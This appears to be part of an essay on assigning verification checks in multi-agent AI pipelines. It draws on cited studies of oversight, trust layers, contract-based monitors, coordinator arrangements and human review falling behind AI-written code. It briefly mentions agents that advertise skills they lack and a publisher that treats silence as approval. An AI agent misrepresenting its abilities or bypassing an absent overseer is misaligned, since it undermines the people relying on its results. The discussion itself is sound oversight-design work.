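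Sending email also adds to the requirement, because some customers have asked the company not to email them. The manager is unlikely to spot their names in a list of 3,000, but a program can compare the list with the company's record of these customers. This is an intermediate check, but it protects them from an error that the manager would probably miss.

### A procedure for assigning the check

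The owner of the check is the stage or person that must make the end check and may refuse the result, whatever other stages have checked. The example suggests a way to choose one:

1. Write down the requirement in the requester's own words. Include anything that the result won't show, such as who may see the accounts.
2. Find who holds that requirement unaltered.
3. Find who sees the actual result and can refuse it before it takes effect.
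4. Name a party that meets both conditions as the owner. If there isn't one, change the pipeline until there is.
5. Mark every effect that nobody can undo, and put a check before it. Whoever makes that check must meet the same two conditions for that effect.
6. Keep any other check only if it saves more work than it takes or catches errors that the owner would miss.

If the manager owns the check and sees the final email before it goes out, the last step gives these answers for the other checks:

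| Check | Would the manager miss the errors it catches? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the plan with the request | Mostly not | Keep if it is cheap, because it saves work |
| Compare the quarterly figures with the audited accounts | Yes, because the email doesn't show where they came from | Keep for protection |
| Repeat the addition | Yes, if she sees only the total | Keep for protection |
| Compare the finished page with the plan | Mostly not | Probably drop |
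| Compare the recipients with the list of customers who declined email | Yes | Keep for protection |

For the first row, suppose the planner drops something important in one run in ten, each of the five stages takes one unit of work, and nothing else goes wrong. If only the manager's check finds the error, the average work per accepted report is 5/0.9, or about 5.6 units. A check that catches every bad plan immediately reduces this to about 5.1 units, plus the work of checking, so it saves work overall if each check takes less than 0.4 of a unit. Comparing one sentence of a plan with one sentence of a request should take much less than that.

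Li and colleagues recommend a similar order for designing oversight. The designer first asks what outside information a judgment needs and whether the system's own record already contains it, then who checks and how often, and finally who may revise the goal. Their last question adds a step missing from the procedure. If the publisher owns the check, sees dollars and concludes that dollars will do, it has changed the requirement rather than checked the result against it. An owner who isn't the requester can accept the result, refuse it or ask the requester, but only the requester can decide that dollars are good enough.

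Li and colleagues also calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step is right with probability at least *p* when all earlier steps were right, a stretch of *L* steps is entirely right with probability at least *p*ᴸ. The longest stretch that meets a target *τ* is

*L*\* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

With *p* = 0.95, a target of 50 percent allows 13 steps between checks, and a target of 90 percent allows only two.

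This formula limits how much faulty work can build up, but it doesn't show that frequent checks make the final result more reliable. Li and colleagues' illustration has 100 steps and assumes that each check corrects an error 99 percent of the time. With checks 13 steps apart, the chance that at least one of them leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8 percent. With one check at the end, the chance that it fails is at most 1.0 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a later check may repair an error that an earlier one left. The single check must also correct errors more often, since the work that reaches it could be wrong 99 percent of the time, and it's generous to assume that it can correct 100 steps as easily as 13.

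### What to leave to the ends

Mittal applies the end-to-end argument directly to networks of agents, where an agent can advertise a skill it doesn't have and the agents that call it can't tell. Mittal proposes a "trust layer" above the protocols that agents use to call one another. It would carry evidence about each agent's reliability, let callers test an agent with questions whose answers they already know, and record its past performance. It would not guarantee that any particular answer is right. Mittal leaves that check to the endpoints, "ultimately the application and its human owners", because only they have the ground truth.

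The division seems right, but "ground truth" is too strong a term for what the manager has. She knows what she requires, but not her company's revenue in euros, or she wouldn't have asked. The revenue example also shows why the layer can't replace an owner. A researcher with a deservedly excellent record could still return dollars because it followed the plan. If the layer scored agents by whether the final report satisfied the manager, it might lower the researcher's rating for the planner's mistake.

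Mittal's evidence is a simulation that assumes each agent's reliability. Without the layer, each agent in a chain of five is right 55 percent of the time, so the final answer is right about 5 percent of the time. With the layer and a check at each handoff that catches half of the errors, the final answer is right more than 80 percent of the time. The simulation used no language model, so it illustrates how errors compound but doesn't measure how well such a layer would work.

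*VReAct* goes further and treats verification as structural, not as an optimization to add when time permits. It borrows software engineering's V-model, which pairs each level of a specification with its own test. One check compares the final answer with the request, another the assembled parts with the plan, and a third each step with its instructions. Each check must be separate from the agent whose work it tests, and that agent can't overrule it.

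Part of this disagreement is only about words, because the end-to-end argument also treats the comparison with the request as necessary. The rest is about the lower levels, which *VReAct* would always include because a rejection then identifies which level to redo, and the system doesn't have to start again. That is a good reason, but it's mostly about saving work.

The pilot study supports the lower-level checks only weakly. It consisted of 47 runs on five questions with a small language model. Agents without verification answered none of the questions and repeated themselves until they reached a limit on steps or on the provider's service. The best version with verification answered four questions and declined the other, and a repeat of the test gave the same result. But this version also had a rule that stopped the agent from repeating an action, and *VReAct* acknowledges that the rule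 alone might explain why the agent didn't get stuck. No run produced a confident wrong answer, so the pilot didn't test the kind of error in the revenue report.

One failed run does resemble the revenue report. The task was to name the son of an Italian navigator who explored the eastern coast of a continent for England. The second step returned the wrong navigator, and the third step used that answer and returned James Cook. Both answers passed their checks because they were of the right type and appeared in the retrieved text. Only a check on how the steps fitted together could have caught the problem early, and the pilot didn't have that check.

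A check against the request can also lose part of the request, because its condition restates the request, just as the plan did. For a question that begins with "who", the best version in the pilot tests whether the answer is a person or an organization. A similar condition for the manager's request might be "an amount of money", which $48.0 million would satisfy.

### Fixed rules at every handoff

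A designer could instead write the requirement once as a set of rules and have a program test every handoff against them. Elina (2026) tested such a system in *Maat*. It compares each message between agents with a contract that lists requirements such as price limits, approved suppliers and tax rules, and it can stop the workflow. The comparison doesn't use a language model.

Elina ran 522 trials in six simulated workflows, including hospital triage and insurance claims, with 6 to 15 agents each. All of them ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The trials introduced errors into the agents' data. In one insurance case, the agents settled on a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810, and the program stopped the workflow before the payment.

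The first version of the paper reported that the system improved scores in all six workflows. Elina withdrew that claim after an audit found that some of the scoring programs had counted any early stop as a success. Of the 94 stops:

- 45 caught an error that the trial had introduced.
- 13 caught a real error that it had not.
- 1 was a legitimate request for help.
- 35, or 37 percent, were false alarms on correct work.

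Most of the false alarms came from a fault that carried over strict settings from earlier trials. Eight happened because the program treated a legitimately empty answer, such as no known allergies, as missing information. Elina has fixed the faults but so far has tested the fixes only on saved results.

When the comparison includes only runs that finished or stopped for a verified reason, scores rise by 8 to 29 percent in five workflows and barely change in the sixth. This favours the checked workflows because it leaves out the runs that the false alarms ruined. If those runs count as failures, the checked workflows score below the unchecked ones in four of the six. A justified stop also earned full marks, so even the 8 to 29 percent gains don't show that the workflows delivered correct results more often.

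The sixth workflow was software development, where several agents go back to the original specification during the work. Elina suggests this is why the outside checks added little. If so, giving every agent the manager's original request might prevent many errors without any rules, although the experiment didn't test this separately.

A rule that the currency must be euros would catch the revenue report's error at the last handoff. At the handoff from the researcher to the analyst, it would cause a false alarm, because the researcher is right to pass on dollars for the analyst to convert. Four of the false alarms in the insurance trials arose in a similar way, when the program compared correct denials of a claim, which pay €0, with the amount due on a valid claim. A requirement for the final result doesn't necessarily apply to earlier stages, so someone has to decide where each rule holds.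 Someone also has to write the contract from the manager's request, because a contract written from the plan would leave out "in euros" again.

### A coordinator that compares the work

Alternatively, one agent can compare the others' work before combining it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements, using six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In one arrangement, the agents worked independently, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In another, a central coordinator assigned the work and cross-checked it.

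They report that errors were amplified 17.2 times with independent agents and 4.4 times with a coordinator, relative to a single agent. It would be easy to read this as 17 times as many wrong answers, but the measure is an estimate of the extra computation that coordination failures cause. The differences in actual success were much smaller:

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Error amplification |
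|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |

Agents with a coordinator failed about as often as a single agent, and independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often. The amplification measure had no significant effect of its own on success once Kim and colleagues controlled for the other measures. The coordinator increased computation by 285 percent. It raised success by 81 percent in financial analysis, where agents could study different aspects of a company separately, but halved success in a planning game where each step depended on the last.

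These results favour comparing the agents' work before combining it. Agents that debated one another did slightly better on average, so the results don't show that one coordinator has to do the comparing.

### The owner as a bottleneck

If one owner has to check everything, the pipeline can go no faster than that owner. This is a serious objection to having a single owner when the owner is a person.

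In June 2025, the head of technology at a software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and about 196,000 proposed code changes. By April 2026, the number of changes had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

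The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This suggests that reviewers paid about as much careful attention in total as before, and gave very little of it to the extra changes.

It isn't clear whether this lowered code quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they point out that many defects don't lead to reversals, including ones that make the code harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, with an unlimited budget for AI tools.

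The best reply is to treat the owner's attention as the pipeline's scarcest resource. Suppose the owner is a manager who can check ten reports a day. If 40 percent of them are wrong, she sends out six good ones. If quick earlier checks reduce the failures to 10 percent, she sends out nine for the same effort. The last step of the procedure should therefore count the owner's time as work, which makes many more intermediate checks worth having.

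A program can also take over part of the owner's check. It could confirm that the email gives an amount in euros and that the amount equals the dollar total divided by the chosen rate. The manager would then read only for what the program can't judge. If there is still too much to check, the remaining choices are to slow the pipeline down or release some results unchecked. Releasing unchecked results with the manager's name on the approval would be worse than having no owner, because other people would rely on a check she had no time to make. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a formal sign-off means little unless the person signing has the evidence, the time and the power to refuse.

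### One owner as a single point of failure

If the owner passes a wrong result, it goes out. Spreading the responsibility over several stages seems safer.

The stage that owns the check is responsible for the final comparison with the request, but it can get a second opinion from another checker. A second checker helps most when it tends to miss different errors than the owner does, and it needs the original request just as much as the owner.

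Giving the check to a person and a model together doesn't always improve it. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. People sometimes missed the AI's errors and sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. The designer can test how well a particular owner performs the check by occasionally submitting a report with a known error.

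Giving more stages the power to reject work also means that more good work gets rejected. If four checkers each wrongly reject 5 percent of good runs, independently of one another, together they stop about 19 percent of good runs. The false alarms in Elina's trials show that this harm can outweigh the benefit. It may be better to let most stages raise a warning and leave the decision to stop with the owner, except just before an irreversible effect.

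The owner may also be absent, for example if the manager is on holiday when the email is ready. The publisher should then keep holding the email, or a deputy she named in advance should decide. If the publisher sends it after a day without an answer, it is treating silence as approval, and the pipeline no longer has an end check.

### Carelessness in the other stages

Agents or people may take less care when they know that someone else will make the final check. At the software company, human review became less thorough as automated review spread, which is consistent with this. But each reviewer's workload doubled over the same period, so overwork could explain the change just as well.

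If the owner's check is imperfect, carelessness in the other stages lets more wrong reports through as well as slowing the pipeline. Suppose the owner misses 5 percent of wrong reports, and the pipeline retries until the owner accepts one. If 10 percent of reports are wrong when they reach the owner, about 0.6 percent of accepted reports are wrong. If the other stages become careless and 30 percent are wrong, the figure rises to about 2.1 percent, nearly four times as high. The average number of attempts rises only from about 1.1 to 1.4, so someone who watched only the pipeline's speed might not notice.

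Removing the owner wouldn't solve this problem. When all the stages share responsibility for the final comparison, each can leave it to another, as the earlier cases of missing checks show. With a named owner, the designer at least has one place to count rejections. If the owner records why it refused each report, a rise in dropped currencies or wrong totals will show which stage to look at first. The designer can also give the routine checks to programs.
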